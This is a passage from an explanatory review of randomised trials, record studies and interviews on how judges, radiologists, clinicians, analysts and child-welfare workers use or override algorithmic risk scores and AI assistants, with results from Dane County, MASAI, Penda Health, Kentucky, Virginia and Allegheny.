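Random assignment avoids the problem when the aim is to compare the judge with and without the score. Suppose 200 people are split at random, so that the judge sees a score for 100 of them and no score for the other 100. Without the score, the judge gives 70 people signature bonds, and the police later rearrest 18 of them but not the other 52. With the score, the judge gives 66 people signature bonds, and the police rearrest 17 of them but not the other 49.

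The trial can show how the score changed the number of mistakes the judge made, but not the total, because nobody knows how many of the people given cash bail would have stayed out of trouble if released. Chance decided who had a score, so both groups should contain about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble. Per 100 people in each group, the judge gave signature bonds to 52 such people without the score and 49 with it. The score therefore led to three more unnecessary bail orders, whatever the total is. It also led to one fewer release followed by an arrest. If the two kinds of mistake count equally, the score caused a net two extra mistakes per 100 people.

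The score alone is harder to assess because it never decided any cases. When it recommended a signature bond but the judge set cash bail, the outcome under a signature bond is unknown. Ben-Michael and colleagues therefore calculated a best and a worst case, in essence by assuming that as few or as many of those people as possible would have been arrested. The range is narrow enough to be useful here because in most disagreements the score recommended cash bail and the judge chose a signature bond, so most of the outcomes that matter are known.

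### No gain from the score, and none from replacing the judge

The judge agreed with the recommendation about 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it, but still went against it in roughly a quarter of cases. The rate of mistakes did not change significantly, overall or among men, women, white or non-white defendants. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that, in cases where the tool recommended cash bail, the judge was good at choosing which recommendations to override.

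Letting the score decide alone would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, without a clear reduction in releases followed by an arrest. If unnecessary bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a release followed by an arrest, the judge was clearly better than the score overall. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the overall result is inconclusive, although the score clearly made more mistakes for non-white defendants. The researchers varied this ratio from 0.01 to 100, and the score was never clearly better than the judge.

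They also looked for cases in which seeing the recommendation would help the judge. The best rule they found was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a violence flag, and this would have prevented only about one mistake per 100 cases.

The language model Llama 3, given the same inputs as the score, was also harsher than the judge. This is weak evidence of what a current model could do with a full case file, because newer models have long surpassed Llama 3 and it did not have the rest of the file.

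All these decisions came from one judge, who may have been unusually good at the task or unusually sceptical of scores. A trial with one judge also cannot show whether a score makes different judges' decisions more alike, which was the main achievement of the sentencing guidelines. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed interim data covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases, and they present their analysis as an illustration of their method rather than the trial's final result.

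### Why better bail decisions might not reduce crime

The full trial also found that the tool moved decisions modestly towards its recommendations (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Among people who scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, 45 percent received a signature bond when the tool was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. Most of the difference was a shift to cash bail of $500 or less.

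New arrests occurred in 28 percent of cases with the tool and 27 percent without it, a difference well within chance. The tool also had no significant effect on missed court dates, days in jail before the case ended or measures of racial fairness.

Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the score did not separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, since people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. That comparison covers only people who spent time out of jail, so it is subject to selective labels too. If judges kept the most worrying high scorers in jail, the score would look less informative than it was.

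The other explanation is that the bail decision had little effect on how defendants behaved. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would behave differently depending on the judge's decision. Even at a score of 5, the tool changed the decision for about 13 people in 100. If 5 percent of those 13 behaved differently as a result, the outcome would have changed for fewer than one person in 100, too small an effect for the trial to detect.

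Ben-Michael and colleagues' measure of accuracy counts cash bail as correct if the person would have been arrested again after release on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented the arrest. A more accurate score could have produced more "correct" decisions without preventing any crime. The teams in the large Colorado county had a better chance of changing the outcome, because an investigation can lead to help for the family or to the child's removal.

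## Randomised trials in clinics and firms

Clinics and firms make large numbers of similar decisions and often find out later how they turned out. For example, a missed cancer eventually causes symptoms, and a badly chosen product goes unsold. Trials in these settings can therefore measure outcomes on a large scale, but they rarely record which cues people used or whether colleagues came to agree more.

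### Sorting mammograms in Sweden

Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read those that scored 10, about 7 percent of the total, and one radiologist read the rest (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

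The AI also marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Radiologists saw the score from the start, but they were supposed to switch on the marks only after reading the images themselves. If a mammogram was in the riskiest 1 percent, they were to recall the woman for more tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The results cover interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between two screening rounds or within two years of the last one.

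| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Screening with AI found 29 percent more cancers with 44 percent fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. It was also followed by 12 percent fewer interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, but that difference could easily be chance, since the confidence interval runs from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The result therefore doesn't establish the "fewer missed cancer cases" that Lund University announced in *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The trial did rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20 percent, which was its main aim.

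Gommers and colleagues also report that screening caught 80.5 percent of the known cancers with AI and 73.8 percent without it (p = 0.031). This comparison somewhat overstates the AI's benefit. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer were found later, during follow-up. If the two groups started with about the same number of cancers, most of the extra ones would not otherwise have been found in that period. Some would have grown until the next screening found them, and others might never have done any harm.

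The types of cancer are somewhat reassuring. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive, mainly small tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were "in situ" cancers, which have not spread into surrounding tissue, and none of the increase was in the lowest grade, the kind most likely to stay harmless.

### Fewer readings and different judgements

Reallocating the radiologists reduced the workload, but it cannot directly explain the rise in cancers found, because no mammogram routinely got more readings than it would have without AI, and most got fewer. Unless the rise was due to chance, the radiologists must have judged at least some of the images differently.

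Dropping the second reading probably led to few missed cancers. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, an earlier analysis of the trial's first 80,000 women by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, cites an estimate that a second reader finds 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women. That would be about 23 cancers in the full trial's AI group. But 85 percent of the cancers found with AI in those first 80,000 women were on mammograms with a score of 10, which still had two readers. If the cancers found only by a second reader are spread across scores in the same way, only three or four would be missed.

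The researchers had intended the score to change radiologists' judgement. Radiologists found cancer in about one in 14 women with a score of 10, compared with one in 5,000 with a score of 1 to 7. Suppose a radiologist notices a sign that the score does not reflect and that is 20 times as common in women with cancer as in women without it. By Bayes' rule, the chance of cancer is then about 60 percent for a woman with a score of 10 and 0.4 percent for a woman with a score of 1 to 7. A radiologist who knows the score should therefore need much less evidence to recall a woman with a score of 10 than one with a low score. This could help radiologists find more cancers without raising more false alarms.

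The marks and the instruction about the riskiest mammograms could also have helped by drawing radiologists' attention to something they had overlooked. Radiologists might have been less tired because they had fewer images to read. The trial tested these changes together, so it cannot show how much each one contributed.

The radiologists did not follow the instruction mechanically. In the first 80,000 women, the AI put 490 mammograms in the riskiest group. Radiologists recalled 189 of these women, and 136 had cancer. Recalling the other 301 would have increased total recalls in the AI group by about a third. Hernström and colleagues see this as evidence that radiologists should have the final say. The evidence would be stronger with a count of how many of the 301 later developed interval cancers, since radiologists may have dismissed some real cancers.

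These results are much better than those of Agarwal and colleagues, whose radiologists were no more accurate on average when they saw an AI's predictions. The Swedish radiologists worked with the AI for many months and learned what happened to the women they recalled. The increase in cancers found was 20 percent in the first analysis and 29 percent in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest the difference could reflect growing experience and trust, but it could also be chance.

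The trial provides little evidence about consistency between radiologists. The same 16 radiologists read images for both groups, rolling a die before each session to decide which group's images to read. Differences in skill therefore cannot explain the result, but the published results do not compare one radiologist's judgements with another's. The second reader could also see the first reader's decision, so agreement between them would not have been independent.

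### An assistant that checks clinicians' notes

Penda Health runs primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. In 2025 Penda tested AI Consult, an assistant that uses OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to check notes as a clinician writes them. A green tick means no concerns, and a yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but they don't have to change anything.

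*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared nearly 40,000 visits at 15 Penda clinics. Penda randomly gave an AI decision-support tool to half the clinicians within each clinic, so differences between neighbourhoods should not explain the results. Independent physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool then looked for errors in the notes from a sample of 5,666 visits. The error rates below are approximate and calculated from the published reductions.

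| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

Penda had used a rule-based program since 2019, and its clinicians already followed the guidelines for some common conditions much more often than was usual in Kenya. The language model could comment on far more kinds of cases than the rules covered.

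The physicians judged the visits from clinicians' notes, so some of the improvement may be in the notes rather than in the care. If a clinician listened to a child's chest but forgot to record it, that would seem to be an error, and a reminder to write it down would seem to prevent it. The physicians also agreed only modestly with each other about which visits contained errors, which would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one. Penda and OpenAI staff ran the study, and OpenAI paid for it.

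Clinicians needed more than access to the tool. In the first weeks, 35 to 40 percent of their visits ended with an unresolved red alert. The share was about the same in the other group, where the software recorded alerts without showing them. Penda then made the tool faster, coached clinicians and told each of them how they ranked against their colleagues. The share fell to 20 percent among clinicians with the tool and stayed around 40 percent among the others. Treatment errors were 4 percent lower with the tool in the first month, which could be chance, and 13 percent lower afterwards. Penda made these changes together and for everyone with the tool, so nobody knows which of them mattered.

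In the same study, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45 to 35 percent among clinicians who could see the alerts, but barely changed among those who could not. Missing vital signs, such as temperature or pulse, triggered a red alert, so clinicians may have learned to check them without prompting. They may also have learned what to write to avoid an alert.

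Njeri, a clinical officer, told Michigan Public (2026) about an infant whose heart made a whooshing sound. She said the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect that she would otherwise have missed, and a specialist confirmed it. Her account illustrates how an assistant might lead someone to an important cue, but a single case can't establish how often this happens.

### Better notes, but no clear effect on recovery

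A second trial measured whether patients recovered. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The researchers followed patients for 14 days and counted treatment failures, such as returning with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or suffering harm from a missed diagnosis.

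Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients with the tool and 2.0 percent without it. But the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients with the tool and only 401 without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the clinician, the odds of failure were 23 percent lower with the tool, and the confidence interval ran from 45 percent lower to 8 percent higher. In absolute terms, the plausible range is from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

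Physicians again rated the notes better with the tool, and the odds that they considered a diagnosis or treatment plan appropriate were about 1.7 times as high. Yet the trial found no difference in how often feverish patients received the right antibiotic treatment, or in how often clinicians diagnosed high blood pressure or malnutrition. The notes may have improved more than the care did. The care may also have improved but made little difference within two weeks, since treatment succeeded for 98 percent of patients anyway.

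Many clinicians did not make full use of the alerts. A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92 percent of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20 percent of these cases, partly in 57 percent and not at all in 23 percent. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified only 28 percent of the time. This looks like automation neglect, although clinicians who saw the patient may have known things that were not in the notes. The trial did not report whether patients did worse when clinicians rejected an alert.

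Unlike the first study, this trial added no incentives to use the tool, which might explain a smaller effect. It also began four days after the first study ended. Any clinicians in the new control group who had used the tool before could have kept habits they picked up from it, which would have narrowed the gap between the groups.

Control groups are a common problem in trials of language models. In *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 experts who had run such studies. The experts described models that changed during a trial and control groups that could easily get AI elsewhere. GPT-4o is also several generations old, but better advice from a newer model would help only if clinicians acted on it.

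### Merchants and vending machines

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override Data-Driven Decision-Making Tools*, worked with a car-parts retailer whose merchants could override software recommendations on what to stock. Their overrides lowered profitability by nearly 6 percent overall. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing but reduced them on mature and declining products.

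This is probably because a program that learns from past sales has little data on a new product, whereas a merchant may know why customers have started buying it. For an old product, the sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows. If so, the retailer would do better to allow overrides only for growing products than to ban them or allow them for all products.

*When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2021) reports a field experiment with a Japanese company that runs drinks vending machines. Workers choosing which drinks to stock followed the algorithm's advice more when it took their own sales forecasts into account. Dietvorst and colleagues similarly found that people accept a model more readily if they can adjust it. Including workers' forecasts can improve the advice if they contain local knowledge, but if they are mostly noise, workers end up following slightly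 worse advice more often.

### Sorting suspicious emails

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a more recent experiment, in which Microsoft tested its own AI agent with 167 professional security analysts. In a simulated task, the analysts sorted real emails that Microsoft employees had reported as possible phishing (attempts to trick people into giving away passwords or money).

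Each analyst judged 25 emails, of which five were malicious. One group worked without the agent. A second saw the agent's verdicts and reasons, with the emails it had classified as malicious at the top. A third saw the emails in the same order but did not know that an agent was involved. The agent had made no mistakes on the original emails, so Bono planted some wrong verdicts.

| Agent's verdict | Analysts who were right, no agent | Analysts who were right, with verdicts |
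|---|---|---|
| Correctly called malicious | 82% | 88% |
| Wrongly called malicious | 52% | 46% |
| Correctly called harmless | 65% | 86% |
| Wrongly called harmless | 83% | 54% |

Only the differences in the last two rows are statistically significant. Analysts overrode the agent more often when it had wrongly cleared an email (54 percent) than when it had rightly cleared one (14 percent), so they could still tell the two apart to some extent. But they missed far more of these attacks than analysts who saw no verdict.

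In a queue of 19 correctly cleared emails and one wrongly cleared email, the verdicts would prevent about four false alarms and cause about 0.3 extra missed attacks. On those emails, they do more good than harm unless a missed attack is at least 14 times as bad as a false alarm, which it might well be for a large company.

The agent helped most by saving analysts' time. Microsoft's product closes the emails it classifies as harmless, so nobody reads them. Bono calculated that analysts working this way would find between 3 and 6.5 times as many attacks per minute, depending on how accurate the agent was and how many emails were malicious. About four fifths of that gain came from the shorter queue and the rest from the verdicts and explanations. In MASAI, the saving also came from deciding which cases needed human attention.

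Bono's figures suggest that analysts add something by checking the emails the agent has cleared, although he argues that they add little because they mostly agree with it. If the agent catches 80 percent of attacks, analysts who check everything would find about 81 percent. If nobody reads the cleared emails, the share found would fall to about 70 percent, compared with 79 percent for analysts working without the agent. Closing those emails unread makes more sense if the agent almost never misses an attack, or if the analysts can use the time they save to prevent more harm elsewhere.

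## Records and observation of systems in daily use

The randomised trials of risk scores each covered one county for a few years at most, so they provide little evidence on whether an aid's influence lasts or whether some officials respond to it more than others. To find out, researchers use court and agency records to compare decisions before and after an aid was introduced, cases scored just above and just below a cutoff, or similar cases that went to different decision makers.

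### Kentucky's judges change course and drift back

Kentucky has scored defendants awaiting trial since 1976, according to *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025). The version introduced in March 2011 was a point score based on 12 yes-or-no questions. Having another case pending added 7 points, for example, and a prior felony conviction added 1. Judges saw only the defendant's risk level: low (0 to 5 points), moderate (6 to 13) or high (14 to 24). That spring, 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those cases.

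In June 2011, a new law required judges to consider each defendant's risk level and recommended no money bail for defendants at low or moderate risk. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) examines what followed, using records of more than a million criminal cases. Judges changed how they set bail, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only a little. Both changes then eroded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime by people awaiting trial also increased.

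Some of this may be due to other changes at about the same time, such as changes in whom the police arrested. Judges may also have drifted back because nobody kept up the pressure. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (Esthappan, 2024) links the decline to waning administrative support for the tool.

### A recommendation without a new prediction

Kentucky's judges already had the risk levels before the law, so researchers can separate the effect of a recommendation from the effect of a prediction, which is rarely possible. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, did this by comparing defendants on either side of the cutoff between moderate and high risk. A defendant with 13 points is much like one with 14, but after June 2011 judges received a recommendation of no money bail only for the defendant with 13.

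Albright measured how much the gap between the two groups grew after the law. A comparison made only after the law would include the effect of their different labels, since a judge may treat "high risk" more harshly whatever the law recommends. Suppose judges waived money bail for 30 percent of defendants with a score of 13 and 25 percent of those with 14 before the law, and for 42 and 25 percent afterwards. The gap grew from 5 percentage points to 17, so the recommendation accounts for 12 percentage points. For defendants with a score of 13, that is a 40 percent increase from the original 30 percent.

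Lenient decisions actually increased by around 40 percent too for defendants near the cutoff, and by 50 percent for low- and moderate-risk defendants as a whole. Some of this increase could have come from judges who had ignored the risk levels until the law required them to look. To check, Albright examined the cutoff between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges' response to the label there suggested that they had already been using the levels in about 80 percent of cases. After adjusting for the remaining cases, Albright found that the recommendation alone increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent near the cutoff between moderate and high risk.

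Judges also became about 15 percentage points more likely to waive money bail for people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge learns nothing new about such a person from a "low risk" label, so better information is unlikely to explain the change.

Albright's explanation is that the recommendation shifted some of the blame from judges to the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. This fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model, in which a mistake is worse for people when they have gone against a recommendation. But judges also learned from the recommendation what the legislature wanted. Judges who simply deferred to the legislature would have behaved in the same way, so bail records cannot show whether judges were deferring or avoiding blame.

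Stevenson and Doleac (2018), in a policy brief on Kentucky and Virginia, describe very large differences in how far individual judges followed the tools. In Kentucky, judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more, according to a paper by Albright that Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova summarise in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Albright also reports that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same risk. Stevenson found no effect on racial disparities in detention after allowing for regional differences in trends, an adjustment that would remove much of the difference between counties.

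### Young defendants in Virginia

From July 2002, Virginia scored people convicted of drug offences, theft or fraud if the state's sentencing guidelines recommended jail or prison for them. The score added up points for factors such as age, employment and past convictions. If it fell below a cutoff, meant to pick out the 25 percent with the lowest risk, a ticked box on the judge's worksheet recommended an alternative such as probation. The judge was free to ignore the recommendation and impose the usual sentence without the written explanation required for sentences outside the guidelines, because both options counted as within them.

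Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges responded to the risk scores, but with no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. Their 2019 draft reports that defendants just below the score cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated than those just above it, and that their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Still, fewer than half of the defendants recommended for an alternative to incarceration received one.

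The draft also compares defendants who were eligible for scoring with those who were not, before and after 2002. Judges sent fewer low-scoring people to jail or prison and more high-scoring ones, so the total hardly changed. If the scores had helped judges lock up the people most likely to reoffend, reoffending should have fallen. Stevenson and Doleac's *Online Appendix* (2023) estimates that the share of defendants convicted of a new felony within three years rose by 0.8 percentage points, from a base of about 19 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval implied by the figures runs from a fall of 0.2 points to a rise of 1.8, so the scores are unlikely to have prevented much crime.

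Part of the reason is how judges treated young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending, so defendants under 23 tended to have high scores. The draft estimates how the scores changed young defendants' sentences relative to older defendants', and simulates what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation.

| Change for defendants under 23, relative to older ones | What happened | With every recommendation followed |
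|---|---|---|
| Chance of jail or prison | +4 percentage points | +15 percentage points |
| Length of sentence | +12% | +53% |

According to the appendix, young defendants received sentences about 23 percent shorter than older defendants with the same score and the same guideline sentence. Courts have long treated youth as a reason for leniency, because young people seem less to blame for what they do. A judge who is lenient with a high-scoring 20-year-old may therefore fully accept the prediction but disagree about what sentence it justifies. Stevenson and Doleac argue that earlier research mistook some of these choices for prediction errors, and so overestimated what algorithms could achieve.

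That defence does not cover the racial disparity in how judges used their discretion. Black defendants received sentences about 12 percent longer than those of other defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. The difference remained after Stevenson and Doleac controlled for a second risk score that included race, so it was not simply a response to risk that the official score had missed.

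The tool also predicted reoffending poorly. When one person who reoffended and one who did not were picked at random, the reoffender had the higher score 58 percent of the time, while chance would give 50 percent. A machine-learning model with more data reached only 59 percent. The defendants had all committed fairly similar offences, which made it hard to predict which of them would reoffend.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum sentence in the guidelines, and offenders just above a cutoff did receive longer sentences. Yet average sentences for rape fell after the score was introduced. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may have protected lenient judges from political attack if the offender committed another crime. The number of such cases is small and the explanation is a guess, but it resembles Albright's account of Kentucky.

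The Virginia scores do not seem to have made sentencing more consistent between judges, whereas the federal guidelines did while they were binding. *Judging Risk*, which combined sentencing data with a survey of Virginia's judges, found that they varied greatly in how they used the tool and were divided in their opinions of it. An optional aid can even create disagreement, as when two judges would both have jailed a low-scoring thief but only one follows the tool's low-risk recommendation. Stevenson and Doleac found that the racial gap in sentences widened in the courts that responded most to that recommendation, although they found no such change across the state as a whole.

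Some doubts remain about whose behaviour these records capture. Most convictions came from guilty pleas, and prosecutors could see the score while negotiating them. Only about 70 percent of defendants who appeared eligible had a score. A prosecutor or probation officer filled in the worksheet, and Esthappan cites research in which court staff adjusted the inputs to such tools until the result matched their opinion. If that happened near Virginia's cutoff, the defendants on either side of it would have been less alike than the comparison assumes.

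### Why an aid's influence might fade

Judges in Virginia, like those in Kentucky, appeared to use the scores less over time. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and Vaithianathan, 2026) found the same pattern in child protection. The study examined a large county in the western United States where, because of a technical limitation, teams could see a risk score in their morning meetings but not in their afternoon ones. The records contain about 130,000 observations from 2020 to 2023, each for one person in one report.

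The researchers compared how morning and afternoon decisions changed after the score became available. When teams had the score, they investigated fewer low-risk reports and more often chose the less intrusive of two kinds of investigation. They treated high-risk reports much as before. The effects were small and appeared mostly in the first months.

Haim and Vaithianathan attribute the decline to routines and workers' discretion. Another possibility is that workers applied in the afternoon what they had learned from the score in the morning, which would make the two sessions more alike even though the score still mattered. This objection does not apply to the before-and-after evidence from Kentucky, because the whole state adopted the law at once.

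An AI system's influence can grow over time. The radiologists studied by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues overrode their AI less in the second year than in the first. A radiologist can look again at the spot the software flagged and often see that it was right. A judge who detains someone because of a high risk score never finds out what that person would have done if released, and so has little chance to learn that the score was useful.

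### Judges who override the algorithm

Judges' falling use of risk scores would do no harm if they mostly overrode the scores that were wrong. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this for bail, where judges must by law release most people and consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime. Bail judges therefore cannot officially justify overriding a score by appealing to other aims, as sentencing judges can.

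Selective labels make overrides hard to assess, as they did in the Dane County trial, but comparing judges who receive similar cases can help. Suppose one judge releases nearly everyone the algorithm recommends for release, and 20 in every 100 miss court or are arrested. A stricter judge with the same mix of cases overrides the recommendation for 10 people in every 100 and releases the other 90, of whom 18 miss court or are arrested. About 2 of the 10 people detained would therefore have done so if released, which is the number expected if the judge had picked 10 people at random. If 4 of the 10 people with the highest risk scores would have done so, the judge did worse than the algorithm would have done by detaining those 10.

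Angelova and colleagues found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most did no better than if they had chosen at random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. These judges seemed to make more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and they reacted less to dramatic events. Esthappan describes one such reaction that the same researchers reported. After a released defendant was arrested locally for a violent crime, judges became more likely to decide more harshly than the scores indicated, even though the defendants before them had nothing to do with that crime.

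A defendant's treatment can therefore depend on which judge hears the case and on what was in the news that week. A ban on overrides would remove both sources of inconsistency, but it would also stop the good judges from correcting the score's mistakes. The judge in the Dane County trial may have been one of these exceptions, because the score never clearly outperformed that judge.

The method assumes that judges receive similar cases, and that the results of lenient judges reasonably indicate what stricter judges' defendants would have done if released. It also assumes that judges pursue only the single aim the law sets. Stevenson and Doleac expect that judges are reluctant to jail young people before trial too. If so, some overrides that look like poor predictions may reflect a preference that the law does not recognise.

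### Managers who hire against a test

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 companies that introduced an online test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. An algorithm rated applicants green, yellow or red based on their predicted performance. Managers could still hire anyone they liked.

After employers introduced the test, new recruits stayed in the job about 15 percent longer. Managers who more often hired an applicant the test rated yellow when one rated green was available had recruits who left sooner. If these managers had known something useful about the applicants, their recruits should have stayed at least as long as other managers' recruits.

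A manager in a town with few good applicants will hire more yellow applicants without overriding anything, so the researchers compared managers with similar pools of applicants. But they could not observe everything about a pool, and the green applicants may already have found other work. Staying longer is also only one measure of a good employee. Fogliato and colleagues cite research on shops whose managers departed from ordering software partly to account for the cost of handling goods in the store, which the software left out. The hiring managers would need a benefit of that kind to justify their choices, because they did worse on the outcome the test was built to predict. Kesavan and Kushwaha's car-parts merchants also did worse overall when they overrode their software.

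### Wrong scores at the Allegheny hotline

In each of these settings, people overrode scores that were working as intended. A fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an accidental test of what happens when scores are wrong. Since August 2016, workers at the county's child-abuse hotline have seen a score from 1 to 20 based on hundreds of items in county records. For a time, the fault caused some database searches to return zero when the true number was higher, so workers saw the wrong score for some families.

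Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova described the fault in 2020 and later extended the analysis in a paper with Fogliato as first author. They recalculated what each score should have been. After the county introduced the tool, workers' decisions moved closer to the scores, but workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. In particular, they did not overlook families whose risk the tool had understated.

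This does not show that anyone noticed the fault. Suppose a family's records justify a score of 15 but the screen shows 8. A worker who reads the records and barely glances at the score will treat the family as a 15, and will seem to have corrected an error. Workers protected families by still reading the records and listening to the call. A worker who had come to rely on the score for the family's history would have lacked this safeguard, which is the danger in Athey and colleagues' model.

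Workers did show a slight automation bias in one situation, when the predicted risk of placement outside the home was 18 or above. They then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate, and they were somewhat more likely to follow a mistaken score. This small administrative requirement may have been enough to discourage justified overrides.

Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Piehl (2012), as described by Fogliato and colleagues, studied Maryland court cases in which someone had miscalculated the recommended sentence. For violent offences, judges gave shorter sentences when the mistake made the recommendation too lenient, but tended to discount the recommendation when the mistake made it too harsh.

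The Allegheny comparison has weaknesses too. Most of the wrong scores were only slightly off, so they provide little evidence of how workers would handle a large error. The fault also did not affect families at random, since a search can only wrongly return zero for a family that has something on record. And a recalculated score may use information that nobody had at the time, for example if the county later identified a different adult as the person suspected of harming the child.

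### Racial gaps at the hotline

*How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues, 2022) examined four years of decisions at the same hotline. The share of Black children investigated was 9 percentage points higher than the share of white children, but the gap would have been 20 points if the algorithm alone had decided. In interviews, workers said they considered the whole situation and made allowances for information unavailable to the algorithm.

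Fogliato and colleagues also found that racial and economic gaps in workers' decisions were much smaller than the algorithm alone would have produced, but no smaller than before the county had the tool. According to Haim and Vaithianathan, however, another study of Allegheny, by Katherine Rittenhouse and colleagues, found that the tool narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in investigations and in removals from home.

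Both estimates for the algorithm alone assume a rule for turning scores into decisions that the county never intended to use. Workers could also narrow the gap either by correcting the algorithm's mistakes about Black families or by overlooking real danger to some Black children. Investigation rates would look the same in both cases, so a smaller gap does not show that decisions were more accurate. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were more mixed than their results on disparity.

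### How judges talk about scores

Records show whether decisions varied with a score, but not how people used it. Esthappan interviewed 27 judges and 46 prosecutors, public defenders and pretrial officers in four large American criminal courts between July 2022 and July 2023, and watched 50 hours of hearings in one of the courts. People in these courts most often said that a pretrial hearing lasts five minutes. In that time a judge has to protect the public, impose the least restrictive conditions the law allows, get through the day's cases and avoid a decision that might end up in the news.

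Esthappan found that judges managed these pressures by using the scores selectively, citing a score when it helped to justify a punitive decision. A score used this way has little effect on the judge's estimate of risk, but it makes the decision look more defensible. This could explain why scores and decisions are related in court records even when outcomes do not improve.

In Kentucky, by contrast, Albright found that recommendations made judges more lenient. The two findings are consistent if judges want protection from blame for whatever they decide. Kentucky's recommendations only favoured leniency, so judges could use them only to justify lenient decisions. Judges can cite a score that comes without a recommendation to justify either a lenient or a harsh decision, and a judge who fears blame for releasing someone has more reason to cite high scores.

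Some judges do not use scores at all. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute published a summary of interviews with 23 judges and other court officials in one state, where a sentencing tool was supposed to identify people who could avoid prison. Judges routinely ignored it and called it "useless" and "a waste of time", and some people did not know that their courts were meant to be using it. When records show that a tool had no effect, this may be because few people looked at it.

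Surveys give a more favourable picture. In a national survey cited by Esthappan, 79 percent of judges said their decisions were always or often consistent with the tool's recommendations. This agreement does not establish influence, because a judge who would have released someone anyway could truthfully give the same answer.

Interviews can reveal the reasons for decisions, which records do not, but they don't show how often each reason matters. Esthappan interviewed 44 percent of the judges who handled pretrial hearings in the four courts, a high share for such research, but those who agreed to talk may have had stronger views than the rest. Judges may also misremember their reasons or prefer not to give them.

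### Radiologists and tools that give no reasons

For *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022), Sarah Lebovitz, Hila Lifshitz-Assaf and Natalia Levina did fieldwork in three departments of a large American hospital, watching radiologists use AI tools to detect breast cancer, detect lung cancer and estimate the age of children's bones. The tools gave no reasons for their results, which often differed from the radiologists' first judgements. This left radiologists in all three departments less certain than before.

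Only the radiologists looking for lung cancer regularly made the AI's results part of their final judgement. They had developed ways to question a result by going back to the image and working out what the tool might have responded to and how that related to their own reading. Radiologists in the other two departments did not do this and left the AI's results out of their final judgements, although the tool was officially part of their work.

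Radiologists who disregard the AI's results are unlikely to catch a tumour that they missed and the AI found. However, questioning the AI takes time that busy departments may not have.

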